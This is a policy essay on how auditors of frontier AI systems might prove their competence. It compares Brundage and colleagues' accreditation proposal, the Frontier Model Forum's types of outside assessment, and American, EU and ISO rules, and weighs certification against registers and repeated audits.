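*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. It argues that auditors need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with additional specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. It says an organisation that lacks some of these skills should bring in others, while a lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have both experience of audits and an interest in the market for them.

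Brundage and colleagues also show how requiring auditors to be independent can conflict with requiring them to be competent. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, so excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. They recommend that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company under audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Someone who recently left the company could work on a narrow technical question under another auditor's supervision.

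The paper's safeguards do less to protect independent understanding. The paper suggests that companies could use AI systems to summarise files that are too sensitive to show an auditor. This would protect trade secrets, but an auditor who sees only the summary can't tell what it left out. The competence rules in the three American laws don't address auditors' use of AI. California requires auditors to exercise independent judgement, which ought to exclude copying a verdict, but the law includes no test that would detect copying.

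The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of advanced AI developers, describes its members' practices in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. It distinguishes several kinds of outside assessment that call for different skills.

| Assessment | What the assessor does | Expertise expected |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Repeats the developer's tests | AI systems, statistical methods and the risk concerned |
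| Methodology review | Judges whether the tests measure what they should | Evaluation science and the risk concerned |
| Holistic review | Judges whether the evidence supports the safety claims | Structured safety arguments and the risk concerned |
| Open-ended assessment | Designs and runs new tests | Drawing out a model's abilities, modelling threats and the risk concerned |
| Adversarial testing | Tries to get past the safeguards | Red-teaming and specialist details, such as alternative notations for chemicals |

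A single "AI auditor" certificate would be a poor way to cover this list of skills, because a person who is good at getting past safeguards may be poor at statistics, and a statistician may not recognise a dangerous chemical written in an unusual notation. The Frontier Model Forum does not specify how assessors should prove any of these skills, and its account does not bind its members. The Forum says standards for qualification and accreditation are at an early stage.

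### Should auditors need a certificate?

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with a basic level, covering AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, and endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Supporters of certification can argue that it would raise the minimum standard. Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 would-be auditors are competent, and that 90% of those and 30% of the rest pass an examination. Of the 66 who pass, 54 are competent, so a company that picks one at random has an 82% chance of getting a competent auditor, up from 60% without the examination.

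Certification can also exclude able people, as a medical licence requirement excludes the pharmacologist. Suppose the same examination is open only to qualified accountants, and half the competent applicants and half the others are accountants. Now 27 competent people and 6 others pass. Of those who pass, 82% are still competent, but there are half as many competent auditors. An entry requirement is worth having only if the people it excludes are less able than those it admits, or if it covers something the examination doesn't.

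This drawback could be serious in a small field. The Frontier Model Forum says few people can both draw out a model's abilities and understand the relevant risk in depth. Brundage and colleagues would allow people without accreditation to do limited work on audits, such as technical analysis, and would offer extra training to academic researchers. A gifted newcomer could then contribute and gain experience straight away, but she could not lead an audit, even if she understood the model better than anyone else on the team.

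A second objection is that the knowledge soon goes out of date. Professional standards often take years to revise, while AI systems can change greatly within months. If a fifth of an exam's content became obsolete each year, only about half would be current after three years (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The objection is much weaker for subjects that change slowly, such as sampling, statistics and ethics. A long-lasting basic certificate with short-lived endorsements for current techniques would reduce the problem, provided that renewing an endorsement required passing a new test, not just attending a course.

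The strongest argument for certification may be that it lets someone punish bad work by taking away the auditor's credential or registration. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. It could inspect audits, impose fines and revoke credentials. One way to inspect an audit would be to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access and compare the conclusions. This could expose careless audits that a complaints system would miss because everybody involved was satisfied.

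Repeating audits would also give auditors the track record they now lack. However, agreement between two auditors is evidence that both are right only if they don't share blind spots or use the same AI system. Records will also grow slowly because there are few frontier developers. If inspectors repeat one audit in ten, chosen at random, an auditor who does 20 has an 88% chance of having at least one repeated, while an auditor who does three has a 27% chance. Inspectors would have to repeat a large share of the early audits to learn much about any one auditor.

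It is too early to require a certificate because nobody knows whether certified auditors do better audits. A register from which auditors can be removed provides most of the same power to punish them and keeps out fewer able newcomers, but it needs inspections as well as complaints to work. California has such a register but no routine inspections, while Illinois requires audits but has no register.

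The table compares what each rule or proposal accepts as evidence of competence. A dash means the rule or proposal does not specifically ask for that kind of evidence.

| Rule or proposal | Status in October 2026 | Credential | Track record | Tested understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human overseers | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Training of an unspecified kind | – | – |
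| EU AI Act, scientific panel | In force | Expertise, with no particular degree | – | – |
| California AB 1405 | Signed, registration required from 2029 | Disclosed if held | – | – |
| California SB 813 | Signed, criteria due by 2028, designation optional | Qualifications, still to be defined | Left to the agency | Left to the agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, audits required from 2028 | – | Experience of employing or contracting with experts | – |
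| ISO/IEC 42006 | Voluntary | Records, among other options | Observation of work, among other options | Examination, among other options |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Voluntary | Depends on the certificate | Depends on the certificate | Examination |
| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit | Voluntary | Existing audit or accountancy qualification | – | Supervised multiple-choice examination |
| UK roadmap | Government plan | Possible later | – | – |
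| Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | Tiered accreditation | Inspected and repeated audits | Basic competence, with no set examination |
| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary practice | – | – | – |
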